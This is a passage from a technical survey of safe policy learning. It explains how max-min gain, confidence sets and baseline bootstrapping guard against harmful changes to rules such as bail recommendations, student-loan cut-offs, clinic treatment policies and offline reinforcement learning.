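A current violent offence adds 2 points towards the flag, or 3 if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge adds 1, an earlier conviction adds 1, and earlier violent convictions add 1 or 2.

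A second rule turns these results into a recommendation. It recommends cash bail, which a person must pay to be released, for anyone with a flag, a serious violent charge or an extradition. For everyone else, it recommends a signature bond (release on a promise to return) if both scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise.

The data came from a randomised trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases, and the judge saw the assessment in 948 of them. The trial varied whether the judge saw the assessment but not what it contained, so nobody with 4 points received an assessment without a flag. However, the cases in which the judge did not see it allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to estimate the effect of showing the judge an assessment and to put the smoothness limit on that effect. This limit is easier to accept than one on outcomes, because effects often vary less from person to person.

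The desired outcome was no new violent crime. Each flag lowered welfare by 1 unit, because it can lead to detention, and each violent crime lowered it by *u* units. Ben-Michael and colleagues think policymakers and the affected communities should choose *u*, so they tried values from 1 to 20.

### When the violence flag could change

The first analysis kept the points system and changed only the number of points that triggers a flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues set λ to *C* times the largest difference between the estimated effects at neighbouring point totals, with *C* between 1 and 10. They also allowed for sampling error at an 80% confidence level.

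When a violent crime was treated as at most 7 times as bad as a flag, the threshold could safely rise from 4 to at least 6, even with *C* = 10. A threshold of 6 would remove 95% of the flags. At higher ratios, the safe threshold depended more on *C*. With *C* = 3, it went back to 4 once a violent crime was treated as 13 times as bad as a flag.

The judge's behaviour helps explain this result. Seeing the assessment had little effect on the judge's bail decisions for people with up to 4 points. For those with 5 points, it increased cash bail by more than 30 percentage points, with no meaningful fall in violent crime. Violent crime fell only among people with 6 points, the highest total in the data.

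To judge which values of *u* are realistic, Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents considered being assaulted as bad as between 5 days and 6 months in detention. If a flag meant a month in detention, *u* would be between 1/6 and 6, and the threshold for flagging should change. But a flag often does not change what happens to the person. If only one flag in three led to a month's detention, *u* would be between 0.5 and 18, and the upper end of that range is high enough to restore the old threshold.

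A second analysis kept the threshold at 4 and changed the points for each risk factor, assuming that the assessment's effect is a sum of separate contributions from each factor. When a violent crime counted as no worse than a flag, the safe rule flagged nobody, since a flag can prevent at most one crime. When a crime counted as somewhat worse, the safe rule gave less weight than the original to violent convictions and current violent charges. When a crime counted as at least 14 times as bad as a flag, the safe rule was the same as the original.

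This second result is fragile. When Ben-Michael and colleagues let pairs of risk factors interact, no change was safe at any reasonable confidence level if a violent crime was treated as worse than a flag. A statistical test gave some evidence of such interactions among flagged people (*p* = 0.067). The result also disappeared when they counted the judge's decision to require cash bail as the harm, instead of the flag. That seems a better measure, since a flag that the judge ignores does little damage.

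### Why the bail recommendation stayed the same

For the bail recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the 1,544 cases in which the recommendation depended on the two risk scores. They again assumed additive effects, measured violent crime, and assigned a penalty of 1 to recommending cash bail.

The existing rule never recommends a signature bond when either score is above 4, and never recommends cash bail when the court-date score is below 2 or the new-crime score is below 3. Even with additive effects, the data could therefore reveal the effect of recommending cash bail to people who now get a signature bond only if their court-date score was 2 to 4 and their new-crime score was 3 or 4. Even there, the estimates depend on very few cases, since only three people with a new-crime score of 3 had a recommendation of cash bail.

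When Ben-Michael and colleagues ignored sampling error, the safe rule recommended cash bail for more of this middle group as the cost assigned to violent crime rose. Those changes disappeared once they allowed for even a little sampling error. When the cost assigned to violent crime was no higher than that of recommending cash bail, the safe rule kept cash bail only for the most extreme scores. At higher costs, it went back to the existing rule.

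The two risk scores did not change, for a different reason. Each has six levels, and some risk factors occur with only a few of those levels, so there was almost nothing to extrapolate from. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for changing a rule does not show that the rule is good.

### When different groups have different cut-offs

A region with a single cut-off has no examples of treatment below it, but a region with a lower cut-off may have some. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2026) uses these differences in cut-offs to improve each region's rule. The method allows similar people in two regions to have different outcomes, and assumes only that this difference changes slowly with the score.

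Suppose two regions lend money to students based on their rank in a national exam, where 1 is the best. North lends to the top 800 and South to the top 600. At rank 600, 80% of North's borrowers and 74% of South's go to college, a difference of 6 percentage points. South wants to know what would happen if it also lent to students ranked worse than 600. It assumes that the difference changes by at most 0.04 percentage points per rank.

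| Rank | North, with loan | South, with loan (possible) | South, without loan | Worst-case gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 650 | 78% | 70% to 74% | 68% | 2 |
| 700 | 76% | 66% to 74% | 67% | −1 |

If these figures change steadily between the two ranks, the worst-case gain reaches zero near rank 683, and South should extend its loans to that rank. Earlier work by Cattaneo and colleagues assumed that the difference between groups stays exactly constant, which would put South's enrolment with loans at 72% at rank 650 and 70% at rank 700. Under that assumption, South would extend its loans further.

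We cannot learn from either region how a loan affects students ranked below 800, because none of them has had one. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider only cut-offs between the lowest and highest now in use. They also assume that moving a cut-off affects only the students whose eligibility changes. This could fail if, for example, a more generous cut-off led students to prepare less for the exam.

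Zhang and colleagues applied the method to ACCES, a loan programme for low-income students in Colombia. In 2010, cut-offs in the country's regions, called departments, ranged from rank 559 to rank 828. The data covered 11,635 applicants in 23 departments, and the outcome was enrolment in higher education. The table uses the smoothness limits that the researchers estimated from the data.

| Policy | Eligible applicants | Lowest estimated enrolment | Extra enrolments, at least |
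|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing cut-offs | 8,971 | 79.44% (observed) | – |
| New cut-offs, no restriction | 9,260 | 80.14% | 82 |
| New cut-offs, no extra places | 8,971 | 79.74% | 34 |
| New cut-offs, departments in the same order | 9,300 | 80.01% | 67 |

The version with no extra places is the most interesting for a government with a fixed budget. It moves 49 places between departments, so 98 applicants gain or lose eligibility. A worst-case gain of 34 enrolments looks high for so few changes. The lower limits are estimates with no margin for sampling error, and choosing the cut-offs with the best estimates tends to favour those whose estimates are too high by chance.

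This version also takes places from some departments with little higher education. Huila, Sucre and Putumayo, which lose the most, had college enrolment rates of 26%, 17% and 12%. Santander and Quindío, where the rates were about 48% and 50%, are among the departments that gain the most. But Cauca, with a much lower rate, has the largest gain. Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee, too, covers only average welfare.

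### Can the smoothness assumption be defended?

People with similar scores often have similar outcomes, and limiting how fast outcomes change with the score is a weaker assumption than choosing a particular curve. In simulations in the supplemental appendix, the safe policy improved on the baseline on average whether the analyst used the estimated λ, half of it or twice it, with larger gains at smaller values. But this was an easy test, because the true outcomes changed much more smoothly than the method required.

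People with nearby scores are not always similar. In Dane County, a 19-year-old with no record who is arrested for a violent offence has 3 points. A 40-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence, with a pending charge and three earlier violent convictions, has 4. It is hard to see why an assessment would affect their cases in nearly the same way.

The larger difficulty is that analysts estimate λ where they have data and then use it where they have none. Among people without a flag, who all had 0 to 3 points, the estimated effect of the assessment changed by at most 1.6 percentage points from one total to the next. Among people with a flag, it changed by up to 43.3 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the smaller figure to predict what would happen if people with 4 or 5 points had no flag. Even multiplied by *C* = 10, that figure allows a change of only 16 percentage points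 per step. Allowing a jump as large as the one among flagged people would require a *C* of about 27.

The smaller figure is defensible because an assessment without a flag gives the judge little reason to act differently. But the two figures largely determine which changes can pass. With *C* = 3, the limit for flagged people is so loose that it rules out almost nothing, so the data can support a more lenient flag but cannot show that a stricter one would be safe.

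Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since 23 departments require 506 separate limits. They estimate each limit from how fast the difference between two departments changes at the edge of the data, then multiply all the limits by a number *M* between 0 and 4. As *M* rises, the gains shrink gradually and the policy moves towards the existing cut-offs.

That is reassuring, but the check is weak for pairs of departments with very small limits. The median limit is quite cautious, as it allows the difference between two departments to change by about half a percentage point per rank, or 25 points over 50 ranks. But the smallest limit is so close to zero that even with *M* = 4 the difference could change by less than half a point across the whole range of cut-offs. A difference that happens to be flat at the edge of the data may not stay flat, and max-min gain favours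 changes that rely on pairs with flat differences because their bounds are narrow. Setting a minimum value for every limit would be a useful further check.

Where it is ethical and practical, an agency can rely less on smoothness by varying the rule slightly. Zhang and colleagues mention the *tie-breaker design*, which combines a cut-off with random assignment. The clinic could keep treating everyone with a score of 5 or more and choose at random whom to treat among patients with scores of 3 and 4. With enough patients, it would learn that the drug helps both groups, and it could lower its cut-off to 3 without assuming anything about λ.

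## What finite samples do to the safety guarantee

The safety guarantee holds only if the ambiguity set contains the true state. A clinic with a limited sample has to estimate that set, and the estimate may leave out the true state by chance. The clinic's decision then depends on whether it takes the worst case before or after it sees the data.

### Taking the worst case before the data arrive

Suppose a clinic is about to run a trial of a new drug, with current care as its baseline. It decides in advance which trial results would lead it to adopt the drug. If the drug changes recoveries by *g*(*s*) per 100 patients in state *s*, and the clinic's plan leads to adoption with probability *q*(*s*) in that state, then

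expected gain of the plan in state *s* = *g*(*s*) × *q*(*s*).

If sampling errors are normally distributed, the trial could produce any estimate in any state, although some estimates would be very unlikely. Any plan that might lead to adoption could therefore lead to it in states where the drug is harmful, so the plan's expected gain in those states is negative. Never adopting the drug has an expected gain of zero in every state. Max-min gain therefore selects that plan, and the trial can't affect the clinic's decision.

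Max-min gain can reject a plan even when the risk is tiny. Suppose the estimate of a drug's effect has a standard error of 3 recoveries per 100 patients, and the clinic plans to adopt the drug only if the estimate is above 4.9. Max-min gain rejects this plan because its expected loss could be as large as about 0.025 recoveries per 100 patients, or one recovery in 4,000 patients. If the drug's true effect were 10 recoveries per 100 patients, the plan's expected gain would be 9.5 per 100.

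Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye prove a similar theorem for pure max-min in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. They assume that the data are normally distributed and that welfare changes in proportion to the share of people who get the new policy. Keeping the status quo whatever the data show is then optimal under two conditions:

- In at least one state, the new policy is no better than the status quo.
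- The status quo's lowest welfare across those states is the same as its lowest welfare across all states.

No plan can beat the status quo in states where the new policy is no better, so no plan's worst case can be higher than the status quo's lowest welfare in those states. By the second condition, this is also the status quo's lowest welfare across all states, which the clinic can guarantee by never changing.

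The second condition can fail under pure max-min. In the original four-option table, option C is worse than current care only in State 1, where current care cures 50 patients per 100. Current care's lowest result is 10, in State 2, so the theorem does not apply to a choice between option C and current care. Under max-min gain, the second condition always holds because the baseline's gain is zero in every state. Max-min gain is therefore more prone to this problem than pure max-min.

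The clinic cannot dismiss the plan of never changing as plainly inferior to another. Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that when their kind of data can leave open whether the effect is positive or negative, then for any plan, however eccentric, no other plan does at least as well in every state and better in some.

### Letting the data narrow the set first

The usual solution is to wait for the data, rule out the states that fit them badly, and take the worst case over the rest. Opocher notes that the state responsible for a worst case may no longer be possible once the data are in, and suggests updating the worst case accordingly. Opocher also points out that an expected loss calculated in advance averages over all the samples a study might produce. It does not measure how good the recommendation from the actual sample is.

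Analysts usually narrow the ambiguity set with a *confidence set*. A 95% confidence set comes from a method whose sets contain the true state in at least 95% of samples, whatever that state is. If the clinic uses this set as its ambiguity set, the policy it picks is no worse than the baseline in at least 95% of samples.

With a finite sample, the safety guarantee is no longer certain. In up to 5% of samples, the confidence set misses the true state, and the clinic may then adopt a harmful policy without warning. The 95% confidence level describes the method over many samples, so it is not the probability that a particular recommendation is safe.

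In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) call such a guarantee a certificate. They prove that analysts lose nothing by getting their certificates from confidence sets. Suppose another method recommends a policy with a guaranteed gain of at least 2, and its guarantees hold in 95% of samples. The states in which the guarantee would be true then form a 95% confidence set. Picking the policy with the highest worst-case gain over that set guarantees a gain of at least 2, and possibly more.

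A 95% certificate also limits the expected loss. Suppose current care is known to cure 50 patients per 100, and a clinic changes policy only when the certificate indicates that the new policy will do no worse. The certificate is wrong in at most 5% of samples, and at worst nobody then recovers. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 recoveries per 100 patients. A clinic that cared only about its worst-case expected gain would still keep current care, which carries no such risk, but one that also gives weight to its own, more optimistic expectations may accept the risk.

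The following example shows how the amount of data matters. A trial estimates that a drug adds 4 recoveries per 100 patients, with a standard error of 3. The one-sided 95% lower bound is

4 − (1.645 × 3) = −0.9,

so a clinic whose patients resemble those in the trial keeps current care. With four times as much data, the standard error would halve to 1.5. If the estimate were still 4, the lower bound would be 1.5, and the clinic would adopt the drug.

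A second clinic has different patients, for whom the effect could be up to 5 lower than in the trial. Even if the clinic knew that the effect in the trial was exactly 4, the effect for its own patients could be as low as −1.

| Amount of data | Standard error | Lower bound, first clinic | Lower bound, second clinic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original trial | 3 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| 4 times as much | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
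| 100 times as much | 0.3 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 | −1 |

The second clinic keeps current care no matter how large the trial is. To switch, it would need evidence about how its patients differ from those in the trial.

### The link to hypothesis tests

The first clinic's lower bound is above zero exactly when a one-sided 5% test rejects the hypothesis that the drug is no better than current care. In this simple case, max-min gain with a 95% confidence set is the familiar practice of making the status quo the null hypothesis. Andrews and Chen show that with one treatment and a normally distributed estimate, no other method with a 95% guarantee tends to certify larger gains.

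The preference for the status quo comes from the criterion, since minimax regret can lead to a different choice at the same confidence level. The ordinary two-sided 95% interval for the original trial runs from −1.9 to 9.9. The midpoint of such an interval is the estimate, so under the midpoint rule the clinic adopts the drug whenever the estimate is positive, whatever the confidence level.

Under the test, the clinic will often miss a real improvement. If the drug's true effect is 4, the clinic adopts it in only 38% of trials with a standard error of 3, but in 85% of trials with a standard error of 1.5.

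Comparing many alternatives makes errors more likely. If a clinic tests 20 useless drugs in independent trials, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) set the lower bounds low enough that all of them hold at once in 95% of samples, then choose the policy with the highest lower bound. For 20 independent estimates, this means subtracting 2.8 standard errors from each, instead of the 1.645 used for a single estimate. Suppose drug X has an estimated gain of 8 with a standard error of 3, and drug Y has an estimated gain of 6 with a standard error of 1. The lower bounds are −0.4 and 3.2, so the clinic picks Y, although X has the higher estimate.

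Chernozhukov and colleagues mainly compare the policies' welfare, but they note that an analyst can measure it relative to a control policy whose welfare is known. The method then becomes max-min gain over a confidence set. They applied their version to 14 American social programmes, split into two groups by the age of the people served. In both groups, they could estimate the return from spreading the budget across several programmes more precisely than the return from spending it all on the programme with the highest estimated return.

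### Do fixed error rates ignore the stakes?

Critics object that conventional error rates ignore how much a decision matters. A test result depends only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so an estimated gain of 4 with a standard error of 3 fails the 5% test, and so does a gain of 40 with a standard error of 30. The 5% error rate is also the same whether a mistake would cause headaches or deaths. Andrews and Chen acknowledge the more general problem that the best decisions in standard decision theory rarely depend on the results of conventional tests and intervals.

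One reply is that a clinic can choose an error rate to suit the decision. The drug with an estimated gain of 4 and a standard error of 3 would pass at any confidence level below about 91%, and 80% may be enough if its possible harms are mild. The limit on expected loss can also guide the choice. If current care cures 50 patients per 100 and the limit is 0.5 recoveries per 100, an error rate of 1% is low enough, because 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

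The clinic can report each drug's lower bound as well as whether it passed. The two that failed have lower bounds of −0.9 and −9.3, and a doctor might accept the first risk but not the second.

This answers only part of the criticism. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that a higher confidence level makes a policy safer but can leave it further from the best one, just as a lower false-positive rate reduces a test's ability to detect real effects. Max-min gain leaves out missed benefits, so a clinic has to weigh them against possible harm when it chooses between, say, 80% and 99% confidence.

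*Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) proposes a method that needs no error rate. The method takes the worst case only over what no amount of data could determine, and averages over sampling error. In one version, the analyst resamples the data many times, calculates each option's worst case in every sample, and compares the options' averages. The paper applies the method to both worst-case losses and regret.

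If the two clinics applied the same idea to max-min gain, the average lower limit would be about 4 for the first and −1 for the second. The first would adopt the drug after the original trial, and the second would keep current care. But this approach gives much less protection against trials that mislead by chance. If the drug actually led to 1 fewer recovery per 100 patients, the first clinic would adopt it after about 37% of trials of the original size, compared with 2% under the 5% test.

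Averaging can also lead to different recommendations than treating the estimated limits as exact. Christensen and colleagues found this for some groups when they used 14 trials of job training to decide whether to offer it to young men and women in Germany. The lower limit for each group was the highest of 14 limits, one from each trial, and the highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high.

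### Guarantees for policies learned from data

A clinic often has to search thousands of possible policies, such as every combination of age and blood-pressure limits. The policy that looks best may only fit chance patterns in one sample. Two of the methods described earlier have guarantees that account for this.

Kallus and Zhou, whose method handles hidden confounding, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

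true gain ≥ estimated worst-case gain − [(*BK* + 3)/ν] × √(2 log(*c*/δ)/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of patients and *c* is 20 when there are two treatments. The result requires four assumptions:

- No outcome is larger than *B* in size.
- Every patient had at least a probability ν of receiving each treatment, even after taking hidden factors into account.
- The ambiguity set contains the correct weights, so the clinic has not set Γ too low.
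- The policy class has limited flexibility, measured by *K*.

If the class includes the baseline, the estimated worst-case gain is at least zero, so the chosen policy can be worse than the baseline by at most the last term. This term halves each time the sample size quadruples, however strong the confounding is. If the clinic has to estimate the recorded chances of treatment, this adds an error that grows with Γ and shrinks as the estimates improve.

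A clinic that always kept its baseline would be safe too. Kallus and Zhou therefore also prove that, with enough data, their policy's worst-case gain approaches the largest gain that any policy in the class can guarantee.

The first guarantee is very loose for samples of ordinary size. Suppose the outcome is recovery or no recovery, so *B* is 1, and every patient had at least a one-in-ten chance of each treatment. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the last term is more than 100 recoveries per 100 patients even if *K* is zero. Reducing it to 5 per 100 would take over 4 million patients. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the formula must hold for every population that meets the assumptions. Still, a clinic could not use this guarantee to show that a particular policy is safe.

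Ben-Michael and colleagues, who improve fixed rules by extrapolation, account for sampling error by enlarging the ambiguity set until, with probability at least 1 − α, it contains every state that unlimited data would leave possible. In the severity score example, the clinic lowered its cut-off to 4 because at least 44 in 100 patients with that score would recover with the drug, compared with 39 without it. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients at each of the ten scores. A margin of error that covers all ten recovery rates at once is about 4.4 points, so the lower limit falls from 44 to 39.6, still above 39, and the clinic still lowers the cut-off. With 100 patients at each score, the margin is about 14 points, and the clinic leaves the cut-off where it was.

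They prove that if the baseline is in the policy class and their assumption about outcomes is correct, then with probability at least 1 − α − δ,

loss relative to the baseline ≤ 8*CR* + 14*C*√(log(1/δ)/*n*),

where *C* is the largest size of any single outcome's value. *R* is the class's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the policies in the class can match a random series of coin flips. A class that can match coin flips closely can also fit the noise in a sample. For most classes in practical use, *R* shrinks at the same rate as the other term. It also depends on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people whom the policies in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. A scoring rule that adds up nine characteristics has a VC dimension of 10. A class with a dimension of 40 needs about four times as much data to get the same limit on *R*.

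This guarantee is also loose. With 10,000 patients, *C* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone allows a loss of 24 recoveries per 100 patients. Both results give clinics a good reason to search among simple policies, but neither can replace a test of the chosen policy on new data.

### Changing the policy only for some patients

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses separate data for that test. It assumes no hidden confounding and that every patient had some chance of each treatment, so sampling error is the only source of uncertainty. Its policies can *abstain*, leaving some patients to a default or an expert.

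The method splits the data into two halves. The analyst uses the first half to find the policy with the best estimated results and all those that do nearly as well. The analyst then changes each near-best policy to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, and uses the second half to choose among the changed policies, scoring abstention as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus.

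The bonus makes it easier to find a good policy. When the treatment effect is close to zero, it is hard to tell from the data which treatment is better, but abstaining scores more than either. Less data is needed to tell when the effect is large. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy that never abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, instead of the usual 1/√*n*. This faster rate applies when welfare includes the bonus. If the bonus is excluded and the clinic chooses at random wherever the policy abstains, the guarantee returns to the usual rate.

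The analyst protects the baseline by giving it to every patient for whom the policy abstains. The analyst prepares several such policies with different bonuses and tests them, from the smallest bonus to the largest, on data not used to choose them. The clinic adopts the first policy whose lower confidence bound on the gain is above zero, and keeps the baseline if none passes. With five policies and an overall error rate of 5%, the analyst uses a 99% lower bound for each.

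Leaving most patients on the baseline can make an improvement easier to detect. Suppose a drug adds 10 recoveries per 100 among a fifth of patients and does nothing for the others. Treating everyone then adds an average of 2 recoveries per 100 patients, and so does treating only the fifth who benefit. If the estimated gain from treating everyone has a standard error of 1.5, the standard error for the narrower policy is about 0.67, because the other patients stay on the baseline and their results cancel out of the comparison. If both estimates equal the true gain of 2, the 99% lower bounds are −1.5 for treating everyone and 0.4 for the narrower policy, so only the narrower policy passes.

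Sawarni and colleagues used simulated data to compare their abstention method with two earlier tests for safe improvement, and with testing the policy that had the best estimated results. Across more than 2,000 runs, the abstention method adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 observations or fewer, testing the policy with the best estimated results worked better. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements most often, and the policies it adopted had the largest average gains.

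## Decisions in sequence and unknown rewards

So far, the clinic has mostly made one decision about each patient. Many policies instead involve a series of decisions, each of which affects what the decision maker faces next. Researchers usually model such problems as *Markov decision processes*. At each step, the decision maker sees the current situation and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new situation. The probability of each possible next situation depends only on the current situation and the action.

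The literature calls these situations "states", but here a state is still a complete description of the world, so it now includes all of these probabilities. Welfare is the average total reward, usually with later rewards *discounted* so that they count for less.

### How one change affects later decisions

Suppose that half of a clinic's patients recover after their first treatment and the other half move to a ward. The ward cures a share *c* of them, and the clinic knows only that *c* is between 0.1 and 0.7. Of every 100 patients, 50 + 50*c* recover. With a new first treatment, 60 would recover at once, 10 would die and 30 would move to the ward. The gain is

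(60 + 30*c*) − (50 + 50*c*) = 10 − 20*c*,

which could be anything from −4 to +8 recoveries per 100 patients.

If the clinic judged each situation separately, it would switch, because it would see 10 more recoveries after the first treatment and no change on the ward. But the new treatment sends fewer patients to the ward, which is a disadvantage if the ward cures most of them. In earlier examples, uncertainty about patients whose treatment stayed the same cancelled out when calculating the gain, but here it remains because the two policies send different numbers of patients to the ward.

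Petrik and colleagues formulated max-min gain for problems like this, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. The analyst estimates the probabilities from records. For each action in each situation, the analyst also sets an error limit on the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. The ambiguity set contains every combination of probabilities within these limits.

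The error limits shrink as records accumulate. In a problem with 25 situations and 4 actions, the limit at 95% confidence is about 7.1/√*n* for an action with *n* records, or 0.71 for 100 records and 0.07 for 10,000. For a dozen records the limit is slightly above 2, and since the sum can never exceed 2, the limit doesn't rule out any possibility.

### Why choosing at random can help

Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible states, in which neither of two alternatives guarantees an improvement.

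| Policy | Reward in State 1 | Reward in State 2 | Gain in State 1 | Gain in State 2 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each alternative half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the decision maker chooses the first alternative with probability *q*, the average gain is *q* in State 1 and 1 − *q* in State 2. The smaller of these two gains is largest when *q* is 1/2. No policy without randomisation guarantees an improvement.

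Randomising did not help for the patients under 40, because the only alternative to the baseline had a negative worst-case gain. It helps here because the two alternatives do well in different states. The guarantee of 1/2 is an average, so a single coin toss may bring no gain, but neither alternative ever does worse than the baseline.

### How far the policy can fall short

The policy with the largest worst-case gain may still be worse than the truly best policy. Petrik and colleagues prove that

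shortfall ≤ [2γ*R*/(1 − γ)²] × (error under the best policy + error under the baseline).

Here γ is the discount factor and *R* is the largest size of a single reward. Each error is the average error limit for the actions a policy takes, weighted by how often it takes them. Errors in situations neither policy reaches do not matter. The shortfall also cannot exceed the baseline's shortfall, because the chosen policy is safe.

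An analyst could instead treat the estimated probabilities as exact and choose the policy that looks best. The corresponding limit for that policy depends on the largest error anywhere in the problem, and the policy may be worse than the baseline.

The formula is informative only with a great deal of data. If γ is 0.95 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part in square brackets is 760, while no two policies can differ by more than 40. The two errors must therefore add up to less than about 0.05 for the formula to be useful. In the problem with 25 situations, that takes about 70,000 records of each action the two policies use.

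### Why the calculation is hard

Under pure max-min, an analyst can find a policy's worst case by working backwards from later situations and choosing the least favourable probabilities at each one. This does not work for the worst-case gain. For example, a less effective ward lowers welfare under both the old and the new first treatment, but it lowers the gain only if more patients end up there under the new one. That may depend on uncertain probabilities elsewhere.

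Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, even when the analyst only wants the worst-case gain of a single policy. A method that solved every case quickly could therefore also be used to solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems quickly. In their proof, they take one of these problems, setting each of several variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, and translate it into a choice of transition probabilities.

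The calculation is much easier if the analyst knows exactly what follows each action the baseline takes. The baseline's welfare is then the same in every state, so max-min gain picks the same policy as pure max-min, for which fast methods exist. The paper's formula for this simpler problem has a minimum over policies where it should have a maximum, and as printed it would select the worst policy.

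This is the basis of an approximate algorithm, which sets the error limits for the baseline's actions to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Petrik and colleagues justify this on the grounds that records often come from running the baseline, so there may be plenty of data on its actions, and that errors in the probabilities often affect both policies in similar ways.

When neither reason applies, the algorithm can choose a harmful policy. Suppose the clinic estimates that its ward cures 40% of patients. Ward care is part of the baseline, so the algorithm treats this figure as exact, calculates a gain of 10 − (20 × 0.4) = 2 recoveries per 100 patients, and adopts the new first treatment. If the ward actually cures 70%, the clinic loses 4 recoveries per 100 patients.

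The algorithm did well in two simulations. One modelled customers using a website, with results averaged over 40 runs. The algorithm reliably improved on the baseline even with few records, whereas a method that trusted the estimated probabilities could do much worse than the baseline. The records came from random actions, so the algorithm succeeded without extra data on the baseline. In the other simulation, a battery owner bought and sold electricity at changing prices. The algorithm gave the best results in most cases, although they were averaged over only five runs.

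### Returning to the baseline where data are thin

A simpler approach is to find a promising policy and test it as a whole, keeping the baseline if the policy fails. But the separate-ranges test can reject a policy that beats the baseline in every state. With any test of whole policies, one doubtful change can also block several good changes.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method that treats each action in each situation separately. If the records contain the action in that situation fewer times than a threshold, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

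For example, suppose the baseline chooses drug X for 50% of patients in some situation, drug Y for 30% and drug Z for 20%, and the clinic has few records of Z. The new policy still gives Z to 20% of patients and gives the better of X and Y to the other 80%. A variant lets the clinic use Z less often if Z looks bad. This variant has no safety guarantee but usually did better in the experiments.

Laroche and colleagues want the policy with the highest estimated welfare among those whose worst-case loss against the baseline is within a small tolerance, whereas max-min gain maximizes the worst-case gain itself. Their method is fast because it relies on counts, but it ignores how much an action matters, so it may copy the baseline where even a rough estimate would show that another action is better.

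They compared methods on a 5-by-5 grid, where a simulated agent had to reach the far corner and sometimes slipped. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, trusting the estimated probabilities improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced very bad policies, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice. Pure max-min did even worse, because its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of moving it toward the goal. The variant of the new method stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs.

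The value of this caution depended on the baseline. In randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, trusting the estimates was safe and gave better results when data were limited. With a very good baseline, only the methods that returned to it avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues out of their comparison because it assumes no error in the baseline's actions. The baselines in the comparison sometimes took every available action, so this would have meant assuming no error at all. Laroche and colleagues also objected that the algorithm needs a further safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test always failed in their experiments.

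Their own guarantee also requires a lot of data. On the grid, if we ignore any estimated improvement, the clinic would need about 33 million records of an action before it could depart from the baseline and still limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 or 20 records, so their good results do not come with a useful guarantee.

Two later versions of the method relax its requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the baseline from the records when nobody can write it down, as may happen when the data reflect people's judgement.

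The need for data remains the main obstacle. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) report in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* that most methods with guarantees work only when there is a limited list of distinct situations, and that analysts commonly use thresholds far below what the theory requires. They combine records about the same unknown quantity. If the chance of slipping is the same on every square of an icy grid, for instance, a slip anywhere is evidence about all of them. Combining records this way and discarding actions that the best policy would never use reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude.

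Other recent work extends the guarantees. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that systems that keep collecting data as they learn improve steadily if each new policy stays close enough to the last. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, their method matched or beat strong alternatives. A policy can also beat the baseline on average and still cause occasional disasters. To reduce this risk, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, block actions that might lead to situations already known to be unsafe. This improved both average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce.

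### Relative pessimism

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying anything new. Its methods are usually pessimistic about actions that the records barely cover. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. *Absolute pessimism* maximises a low estimate of a policy's welfare, as in pure max-min. *Relative pessimism* maximises a low estimate of the policy's gain over the one that produced the records, as in max-min gain.

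Their method trains two programs against each other. One produces a policy, and the other searches for estimates of the actions' values that make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the baseline. A setting, β, controls the size of the second program's penalty for estimates that conflict with the records.

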